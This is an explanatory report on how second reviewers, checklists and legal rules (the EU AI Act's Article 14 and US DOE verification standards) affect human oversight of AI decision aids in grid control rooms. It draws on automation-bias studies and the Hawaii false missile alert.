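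Extra layers of review can also depend on one another. Suppose four reviewers would each miss 30% of errors working alone. If their misses were unrelated, fewer than 1% of errors would get past all four. If each reviewer were highly dependent on the one before, about 8% would get through, according to the nuclear handbook's formula. If all four read the same AI summary and nobody opened the documents behind it, an error that fooled the first reviewer might fool everyone, in which case 30% would get through.

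Stein expects the main dangers to develop gradually. Reviewers may come to assume that the AI has flagged every problem. They may stop reading long documents closely, lose the skills needed to check the AI, or assume that a colleague has done the checking. This would happen only with a good AI, because an organisation would soon abandon one that was often wrong.

These predictions are reasonable, but direct evidence is scarce because few regulators use AI this way yet. Stein draws mainly on medicine, aviation and the military, where people decide quickly. For example, he supports the worry about shared responsibility with an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals, as in Skitka's simulated flights. It is not known whether this would also be true of teams with six months to decide.

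### Would real operators do better or worse than people in the laboratory?

Control rooms differ from the laboratory experiments in several ways. Some of these differences could lead real reviewers to catch more errors than the participants did, and others could lead them to catch fewer.

Most of the deadlines in the experiments were much shorter than those in grid operation and nuclear review. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes a typical case, in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic. Working alone, they made errors about 15% of the time when they had 6 or 8 seconds and 20% when they had 5. Results like these may apply to the last moments before two aircraft come too close. They are probably too pessimistic for grid operators planning tomorrow's power flows, who have time to run another simulation, as long as they use that time to check.

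Using students probably makes the results somewhat too pessimistic for licensed operators. Stein reports that, in systematic reviews, experts were generally less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune. A licensed operator knows what normal readings look like and may recognise an implausible recommendation at once. Operators also have more to lose than volunteers, which may make them check more carefully.

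The advantage may be smaller than operators think. In one set of simulator experiments, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said that they would not. Professionals made a similar error in 2003, when operators of the US Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and training that had not emphasised checking them. In the Turin data, people who were more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more, although nearly all of them were students.

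Errors are much more frequent in experiments than in a good control room, which makes the results too optimistic. In the 2026 nurse trial, for example, there was more than one planted error for every two doses. Suppose an AI aid in a grid control room makes 20 recommendations per shift, and one in 1,000 is wrong. If the operator rejects 40% of the wrong ones, the supervisor will see a wrong decision about once every 83 shifts, or two or three times a year.

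Rare errors also make objections less credible. If this supervisor catches 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly objects to 2% of the right ones, only about 1 objection in 43 will be justified. The operator will learn that the supervisor's doubts are nearly always unfounded, and the supervisor may learn to keep quiet. The circuit-board experiment comes closer to these conditions than most experiments do, because the robot missed nothing for most of the session. Stein reports that training can reduce automation bias, especially when trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation and are not just warned that failures are possible.

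**Strangers and standing crews.** It is hard to say whether second reviewers work better in standing crews than among strangers. Familiarity may make it easier to speak up, as the evidence on cockpit crews suggests, but it can also make checking seem less necessary. Shared training and habits also make crew members more likely to make the same mistakes.

Differences in rank could make a second review more or less effective. Most laboratory partners were equals. When a junior operator has to check a senior one, the laboratory results are probably too optimistic, because the junior may notice an error and say nothing. A supervisor has the authority to object, so deferring to the operator is less of a concern. But the supervisor may still defer to the AI, and may have less recent practice at the task than the operator.

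Most participants first used the aid on the day of the experiment, whereas control-room operators may use one for years. The results are therefore probably too optimistic. In the Berlin chemical-plant simulation, people with partners checked less as a 48-minute session went on. If Stein is right about habit and fading skills, years with a reliable aid would reduce checking further. Over years of use, operators can also learn that an aid tends to fail in particular conditions, such as storms or unusual maintenance work. A short experiment cannot capture this benefit, and operators will gain it only if the aid fails often enough for them to see the pattern and somebody tells them about the failures on other shifts.

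In many experiments, participants could see the correct answer, as on the gauges in Skitka's simulated flights. The results are too optimistic for decisions where the answer can't be checked this way. Forecasts of tomorrow's power flows depend on the weather, and measurements can be wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that the GridOptions tool still needs a way to quantify uncertainty, so neither the operator nor the reviewer can tell from the tool how much to trust each plan. When the evidence is unclear, a reviewer has less reason to contradict a colleague who has already decided.

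Uncertainty also makes it harder to learn from experience. If an operator reroutes power to prevent an overload and no overload occurs, the rerouting may have worked or may have been unnecessary. In the experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, although the nurses and students did not always learn them. In a control room, often nobody knows whether a step was needed, so a reviewer who approves an unnecessary one may never find out that it was a mistake.

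## When do laws and operating rules require a second person?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of all systems it classes as high-risk, but it requires two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. A grid company could meet the general oversight requirement with one operator. The US Department of Energy's much older rules for checking equipment give more detail about how a second person should work.

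### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text with the amendments of July 2026. The article applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a grid company. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things.

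| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the supervisor in the grid example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies | Know which sensors the aid relies on, and notice an implausible reading |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember how easy it is to accept a recommendation without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "overloaded" describes the line now or in a forecast |
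| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Refuse the disconnection |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch off the aid |

The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no general number of overseers. The power to stop the system is also of limited use here. Switching off a faulty aid prevents further bad advice, but if the line really is overloaded, somebody still has to deal with it.

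### The one rule that requires two people

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera footage with a database to find out who the person is. It does not cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

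The Act's introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule. A wrong disconnection can also have serious consequences, so this does not explain why the rule covers only biometrics. One possible reason is that there is often time to get a second opinion on an identification, but there may not be when a line is overloaded.

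The rule does not require two people in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

Article 14(5) also doesn't require an independent check in the sense used here. Both people verify a match that the system has already proposed, so each does a primed check. The word "separately" suggests that each must make their own judgement, but the article doesn't explicitly require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second.

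The meaning of that word could matter a lot, because two people could both confirm a match whether or not the second relies on the first. Suppose each person would accept 20% of the system's false matches. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of false matches get past both. If the second person is highly dependent on the first, the figure is 12% under the nuclear handbook's formula.

### Which control rooms does the Act cover?

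The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The two-person rule does not apply to these systems, because Article 14(5) refers only to the annex's biometric entry.

The infrastructure entry does not list air traffic control or chemical plants. Civil aviation has its own EU regulation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14, but taking them into account is weaker than applying them directly. The annex does not name nuclear plants either, although an AI safety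 component in one might count as part of the electricity supply.

Even in an electricity control room, an AI aid is covered only if it is a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, an aid is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or optimising performance, do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

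The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that are hard to reconcile. One high-risk example is AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. But the examples that are not high-risk include AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it only "enriches" the operator's decision-making. The aid in the grid example fits both descriptions, because it supports a decision about disconnecting a line and an operator checks its advice.

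AI that warns a control centre of a likely outage is also not high-risk in these examples, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage, and the operator decides how to respond. This reasoning relies on the operator to catch the mistake, but automation bias makes that less likely. The Commission also describes this kind of system as one precaution among several, which is a better reason for treating it as lower risk, provided that people keep using the other precautions.

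The examples may change because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a draft for comment, and the infrastructure page refers readers to them. For now, a provider could reasonably argue either way about whether a tool like GridOptions, which offers operators plans for preventing overloads, is high-risk.

### When do the duties start?

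The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November commentary, still gives that date. It notes that the date is fixed whether or not the standards are finished, and advises companies not to expect another extension.

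Some control rooms may not have to comply even after the deadline. If an aid is on the market or in service before then, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private grid company that installs an aid in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could use it for years without having to meet the Article 14 duties.

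A weaker duty already applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Under the amended text, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual, so an organisation can meet this duty without showing that a supervisor understands how the aid fails.

### Can anyone prove that an overseer was aware of automation bias?

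Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias but does not explain how, and it does not directly require anyone to reduce the bias.

The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many alarms one operator handles, how much training people get and who works the night shift. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes. Their reading is plausible, but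 courts have not been able to test it because the duties do not apply yet.

Awareness is also a state of mind, but this alone does not make the duty unenforceable, since courts establish states of mind such as intent in criminal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not do enough by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If overseers still follow the system uncritically, they argue, that could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

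A weakness of this argument is that people can be aware of the problem and still make the error, as many of Vicente and Matute's participants did. A provider could have made overseers fully aware of the bias without preventing it. The case against that provider would have to rest on the general duty of effective oversight, not on the awareness clause.

Automation bias is difficult to prove from a single decision. Suppose supervisors miss 30% of wrong decisions when no AI is involved and 50% when an AI has recommended them. If the AI's only effect is to add misses, 60% of the wrong approvals would have happened without it. An investigator examining one wrong approval would have to conclude that the AI probably didn't cause it, even though the AI had made the supervisor much worse at checking.

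A long record would help, but good control rooms have few errors to record. Even if the investigator knew the 30% figure for certain, they would need about 44 wrong decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 50%. A supervisor who sees two or three wrong decisions a year, as in the earlier example, would take roughly 18 years to reach that number. Combining the records of ten supervisors would cut this to about two years, but the result would describe the control room, not any one person.

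In many cases, nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring, where the provider and the deployer may disagree about whether a selection was fair. When grid operators act to prevent an overload, they may not know whether it would have happened without their action.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts will have to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine what overseers were told about the bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal a supervisor who approved 20 disconnections in two seconds each, but they are less useful for judging one who spent a minute on each, since people can look for a long time without noticing an error.

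The duty could also lead a provider that fears a fine to design its system so that people reject good advice too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may accept this, since it names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. That choice may protect human autonomy in hiring or lending, but in a power grid, wrongly rejecting a warning can be as dangerous as wrongly accepting one.

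In a credit score case under European data protection law, the EU's highest court considered whether the automated score had been decisive for the loan decision, even if a person formally had the power to decide otherwise. On this view, a person's signature is not enough to show that a human made the decision. The rule concerns decisions based on personal data, so it would not normally cover a decision about a power line.

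### An older rule for checking equipment

The US Department of Energy's standard on independent verification, DOE-STD-1036-93, separates the verifier in time and distance from the person who performed the action, which limits how much one can influence the other. Seeing a completed form or already trusting the colleague's work may still influence the verifier.

The standard prescribes concurrent dual verification, with both people present, for actions that cannot safely be checked afterwards. Disconnecting a power line that supplies a hospital could be such an action, because a later check might find a mistake only after the hospital had lost power.

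These checks suit actions better than judgements. A procedure can specify whether a valve should be open or closed, but it cannot specify in advance whether a particular line should be taken out of service at a given moment in a storm. A verifier could correctly confirm that the operator had opened the recommended switch even though the recommendation was wrong. To catch that error, the second person would also have to verify the reasons for the action.

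### Independence, time and measurement

The Energy Department's standard is the clearest of these rules about independence, although it allows less independence when a later check would be unsafe. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires separate verification of biometric matches but lets both people see the system's answer. The Act does not require a second check for infrastructure, independent or otherwise. Article 14 allows a grid company to blind a second reviewer but does not require it. Blinding seems to reduce deference in some settings.

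Article 14 does not set a minimum amount of time for oversight. A lawyer could argue that oversight is not effective if the overseer has only five seconds, or that the "necessary support" deployers must provide includes enough time. The biometric rule gives some protection because the deployer cannot act until two people have confirmed the match. Concurrent verification can have the same effect if the action has to wait for the second person. In the grid example, waiting is not always safe because the line may overload. The separation in time that the Energy Department prescribes does not guarantee an unhurried check either, since a verifier who arrives an hour later may still be in a hurry.

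Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that the control room has trained its supervisors and that the aid has a stop button. An experimenter could plant wrong recommendations and count how many the supervisors approve.

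A check can be formally in place and still achieve little, as Watson and Sides found at their British nuclear client. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system because of the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

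## How can a second check be arranged when minutes matter?

Under the AI Act, a grid company can decide whether a supervisor must approve a disconnection before the switch opens. Waiting for approval can prevent a mistake, but it also gives an overloaded line more time to fail. To compare the risk of a mistaken disconnection with the risk of a line failure, the company has to measure both in the same unit.

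### When is a check worth its delay?

A check before action pays if:

*p·d·L* > *c·t* + expected cost of wrongly rejected decisions

Here *p* is the chance that a decision reaching the reviewer is wrong, *d* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching one. The check takes *t* minutes, and *c* is the loss from each minute of delay. *L* and *c* can use any unit of loss, as long as it is the same for both.

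The table uses invented numbers and ignores wrong rejections. In every row *p* is 0.02, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 2.

| Check | Share caught (*d*) | Minutes (*t*) | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Hurried, but no time saved | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Hurried, in half the time | 0.25 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The second row could describe a supervisor who skims the readings because of an "urgent" banner but still needs three minutes to reach the desk and sign, which is worse than no check. The third check is worth doing, but only half as valuable as the unhurried one. If haste cuts the catch rate and the time in the same proportion, it reduces the benefit and the harm from delay equally, so it can't improve a check that was already worth doing. Hurrying improves such a check only when it cuts the time by a larger proportion than the catch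 rate. For example, if the 1.5-minute check caught 40% of errors, it would be worth 5, more than the unhurried check.

Wrong rejections can cancel out the gain from a second check. Suppose the supervisor wrongly rejects 2% of correct decisions. If each wrong rejection causes a loss of 100, the net benefit of the unhurried check falls from 4 to about 2. If each causes a loss of more than about 200, the check does more harm than good.

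The share of errors a second reviewer catches depends heavily on how the company arranges the check. In an earlier invented example, a blinded reviewer caught 70% of the errors an operator had accepted, while a reviewer who saw both the AI's advice and the operator's acceptance caught 20%. A three-minute check then brings a benefit of 14 with the blinded reviewer or 4 with the other, against a loss of 6 in either case.

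The error rate may also change once a check exists. *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for hospital pharmacists, reports that critics of double-checking worry it creates a false sense of security. In the example, the expected loss per decision is 20 without any check. The unhurried check lowers it to 16, with 10 from missed errors and 6 from delay. But if the operator relies on the supervisor and starts making errors 3% of the time, the loss rises to 21, which is worse than having no check.

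Assuming that every minute of delay does the same harm is a simplification. An overloaded line might run for five minutes with almost no harm and fail in the sixth. In that case, the company needs to know whether the check will reliably finish within five minutes, and the average harm per minute is of very little use.

### Before, afterwards or not at all

A supervisor can also check after the switch has opened. This causes no delay, but some of the harm may already be done. If a later check can still avert a share *r* of the loss, its benefit is *p·d·r·L*. Leaving aside the supervisor's wages, checking first is better only if:

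*p·d·L*·(1 − *r*) > *c·t*

With the numbers for the unhurried check, this becomes 10·(1 − *r*) > 6, so the company should check first only if less than 40% of the loss can be recovered afterwards. The real threshold may be lower, because a supervisor who checks afterwards can take longer and catch more.

| | Enough time to check first | Not enough time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | Check before acting, such as before cutting the only line to a hospital | Check the plan in advance, and build in safeguards |
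| Easy to undo | Usually act, then check | Act, then check while staff can still reverse it |

Some decisions don't need a second person. If the stakes are low, even a later check may not be worth the supervisor's time. A check is also close to worthless if the reviewer can consult only the screen that misled the operator, since *d* will be near zero. When errors are rare, a delay is justified only if the stakes are high. If only 1 in 1,000 decisions reaching the supervisor is wrong, the three-minute check is worthwhile only when each error would cost more than 12,000.

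The hardest case is an irreversible action that nobody has time to review. A company can do most of the checking before an emergency. For example, one engineer could propose a rule that an operator may disconnect a certain line if two separate meters show a load above a set limit. A second engineer would have days to look for flaws before agreeing to it. During the emergency, someone only has to check both meters against the limit, which is the kind of check people do well. The rule will not cover every emergency, so the operator still needs authority to depart from it.

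Better design can also replace a check that nobody is free to do. For health workers who work alone, ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, suggests prepackaged doses, prefilled syringes and separating drugs with similar names. It also cites barcode scanning as a check built into the system.

### What should the reviewer have to look at?

If the supervisor has only two minutes, the form of the check matters. A Canadian hospital compared two checklists in a simulated chemotherapy unit. Ten nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps that a colleague had programmed, using the unit's existing checklist for seven and a redesigned one for the other seven. They did this while caring for their own patients and handling interruptions.

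| Error | What the redesign changed | Caught with old list | Caught with new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Added an item to compare the armband with the drug label | 15% | 80% |
| Drug label does not match the doctor's order | Nothing: both lists said to compare them, without saying which details | 45% | 60% |
| Pump programmed wrongly | Put the items in the order of the pump's screens | 90% | 80% |
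| Order unsuitable for the patient | Added a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense | 0% | 0% |

Only the improvement for wrong patients was statistically significant. The old form also included an instruction to check the armband, but it was at the top and nurses routinely ignored it. With the general reminder to think, nurses caught none of the 30 unsuitable orders. Recognising those orders takes clinical knowledge, so they may have been too hard to catch with any checklist. The study did not test a specific item for them.

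The published totals are inconsistent. The nurses reportedly caught 38% of all errors with the old list and 55% with the new one, but the counts for the four error types give totals of 48% and 58%. By those counts, the nurses caught 13 more errors overall with the new list, which equals the gain from the armband item.

The new list was also supposed to make the check more independent. With the old one, nurses had to start with details that appeared only on the label or the order, so they knew what to expect before they looked at the pump. With the new list, they started at the pump but did not catch more programming errors. The researchers concluded that the new list had only changed the source of the nurses' expectations. Nurses now copied the pump's settings, which were sometimes wrong, and then expected to see the same values on the order.

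Checks took about two minutes with either list, so specific items need not slow people down. For the supervisor in the grid example, "compare the aid's load figure with the meter at the other end of the line" is likely to work better than "confirm that the recommendation is reasonable". But such an item helps only if somebody foresaw the error, so a supervisor who works through a good list may still approve a disconnection that is wrong for a reason the list doesn't cover.

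*Check Mate*, a 2018 paper on high-hazard industries, offers a framework for choosing what goes into a check. Watson and Sides divide the work into agreeing what each kind of check means, deciding where the risks require one, putting it into practice, and finding out whether it is reliable enough. They warn that organisations often add a check as a "knee-jerk" reaction to an accident, without asking how the check itself could fail or what other work it will disrupt. They also want organisations to rely on another person only after ruling out engineered safeguards.

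Watson and Sides' practical advice fits the chemotherapy results. A checklist should name the values to check and where to find them, and leave out minor risks to stay short. The reviewer should know which failure the check is meant to prevent and, if independence matters, should use different sources of information from the first person. When staff depart from the procedure, Watson and Sides suggest that managers consider redesigning it before trying to enforce it. For instance, if supervisors always ask the operator for the answer, the meters may be too far away to read in two minutes.

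Watson and Sides's framework is a useful list of things to settle in advance. But they do not report that anyone at their nuclear client caught more errors after using it, so it is not evidence of how much a well-designed check would achieve.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) set out the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and phone networks.

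At 8:05 that morning, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the officers who had just come on duty and pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the drill script and included "This is not a drill", a sentence meant for real alerts.

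Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. According to a written statement, the officer at the alert terminal heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 that officer chose the template for a live alert, and the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes. The prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts and did not show the message again. Like the general reminder on the chemotherapy checklist, it required a judgement without directing the user to any evidence.

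Nobody else had to approve the alert. The incoming shift's supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. The other officers were present but did not serve as a check, because nothing required them to look at the terminal. They knew it was a drill, but learned that a real alert had gone out only when the sender's phone sounded at 8:08.

*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to the Senate, argues that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the alert, since only the sender thought the threat was real. That is probably right for this accident, but it depends on the other officers having heard the word "exercise" in the recording. If the recording had left it out, the second officer could have made the same mistake. Only a call back to Pacific Command, which knew there had been no launch, would have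 provided independent information.

A read-back, in which the listener repeats a message to the caller, might also have exposed the misunderstanding. An officer who replied "missile inbound, not a drill" would have given the supervisor a chance to correct the mistake. But a read-back tests only whether the listener received the message correctly, so it doesn't catch a caller's own error.

The officer may not have misheard. At the time of the preliminary findings, the officer had refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that the officer knew about the drill and picked the wrong template by accident. In its final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), the FCC accepted that the officer believed the threat was real. A second officer could have caught a misheard call by questioning it, or a wrong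 template by reading the screen. The FCC's recommendation that more than one qualified person "validate the message content" applies more clearly to reading the screen than to questioning the call.

The agency soon brought in a two-person rule, which requires two qualified officers to sign in and validate every alert, including tests. Applying the rule to tests gives officers practice and guards against a test going out as a real alert. But it could also make the second sign-off routine, since nearly everything the second officer approves will be harmless.

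### What would the second officer cost in a real attack?

Under the plan in the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions with Answers* (2017), Pacific Command would notify the state about five minutes after a missile launch from North Korea, and the state would warn the public within another two. The agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) puts the flight at about 20 minutes. People would therefore have roughly 13 minutes to find shelter.

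Each minute spent on a second approval would use about 8% of that time. If a second officer is already at the terminal and needs 15 seconds, the loss is about 2%. If the first officer has to spend three minutes finding someone, the loss is 23%. The rule therefore causes little delay only if the agency always has two officers within reach of the terminal, including at night and at shift changes.

Other delays could matter more. A state official quoted by Government Technology expected activating the sirens and other alerts to take three or four minutes rather than two. RAND's *Deadly Delay* (2018) reports indications that a phone alert may sometimes take 12 to 15 minutes to arrive. With that delay, an alert sent seven minutes after launch would reach people 19 to 22 minutes after launch, when the missile might already have landed. This is a worst case. According to McGinnis, the major phone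 companies transmitted the false alert on 13 January within seconds.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what share of the alerts officers are about to send is false. Suppose that losing a minute in a real attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alert, and that the second officer stops 90% of false alerts. A one-minute check then does more good than harm only if more than 99% of those alerts are false. For a 15-second check, assuming the delay does a quarter of the harm, the threshold is about 97%. Hawaii may well meet these thresholds in peacetime, because missile attacks are so rare. During a war it might not, and the same rule could then be dangerous.

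This calculation leaves out the worst possibility, a second officer who blocks a real alert. Under a strict two-person rule, no alert goes out if that officer disagrees, hesitates or has left the room. The agency needs to decide beforehand what to do in those cases. It could send the alert after 30 seconds unless the second officer gives a specific reason to stop it. An unfinished check would then count as approval, which is a bad default for disconnecting a hospital but may be the right one for a warning that people have 13 minutes to act on.

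Hawaii also lacked a quick way to undo the alert. At 8:12 the agency cancelled further transmission, but this did not tell people who had already received the warning that it was false. The first official denial on social media came at 8:20, and the correction went out over the original alert systems at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no procedure for a false alert, so staff had to work out which type of message to use and then write it.

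The agency has since prepared a correction template. A correction sent within two minutes would have shortened the false alarm from 38 minutes to two, without delaying a real alert. People would still have been afraid for those two minutes, and some could have been hurt running for shelter. But where a slow check would lead to deaths, making the action easier to reverse may be a better first step than adding a second approval.

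### How can a control room measure its own reviewers?

The formula's accuracy depends on the numbers a company puts into it, and few companies know what share of errors their reviewers catch. To measure this, staff can plant known errors in some decisions, mix these with correct ones, and record what the reviewer decides and how long each review takes. As in the proposed experiment on urgency, they also need to count the correct decisions that the reviewer rejects.

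Testing checks at several time limits shows how long a check should last. Suppose a company did this and got the catch rates below, which are invented, and that the error rate, loss and cost of delay are the same as before.

| Minutes allowed | Planted errors caught | Benefit | Cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 42% | 8.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 10.0 | 6 | 4.0 |
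| 4 | 53% | 10.6 | 8 | 2.6 |

An extra minute costs 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate by more than 10 percentage points. The second minute does, but the third does not. A company would choose four minutes if it considered only the catch rate, or one minute if it considered only speed.

Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Even with 100 planted errors at each time limit, the company could tell 25% from 42% but not reliably 42% from 50%. The company can therefore more safely use the results to compare arrangements, such as blinded and primed checks, than to rank supervisors. Individual feedback may still be worthwhile, because expecting it stopped people from loafing in one of the Berlin experiments.

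The FCC's final report recommended regular tests in a closed environment, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). A grid company could run such tests on a simulator that replays past shifts at their original speed. Supervisors would know they were being tested and would probably look harder than usual, so the measured rate of errors caught is likely to be too high. The tests could still be used to compare two review arrangements if the extra effort raises both rates by a similar amount.

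Planting errors in live work would give a more realistic figure, but a planted error that the supervisor misses could take effect. The company would need a separate barrier to stop the switch from opening, and that barrier could fail or block a real command. A real emergency might also begin while the supervisor is busy with a fake one.

Frequent tests can also lead people to mistake real errors for tests. In the earlier grid example, a supervisor sees about three wrong decisions a year. If the company plants one more each week as a test, about 94% of the wrong decisions the supervisor sees will be tests. A supervisor who notices something alarming may reasonably assume it is another test and respond too slowly. The Hawaii officer made the opposite mistake by taking a drill for an attack.

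Clear labels prevent both mistakes, but they also lead the reviewer to expect an error. The FCC advised agencies to avoid phrases such as "This is Not a Drill" in tests, to separate test software from live software, and to think carefully before running unannounced drills. Following this advice makes a control room's drills less realistic. The control room can recover some realism by planting errors in reviews of decisions that have already taken effect, where reviewers need not know which cases are fake and a missed error cannot open a switch. Those reviews have no two-minute deadline unless the company imposes one, and someone must remove the fake cases before staff act on the findings.
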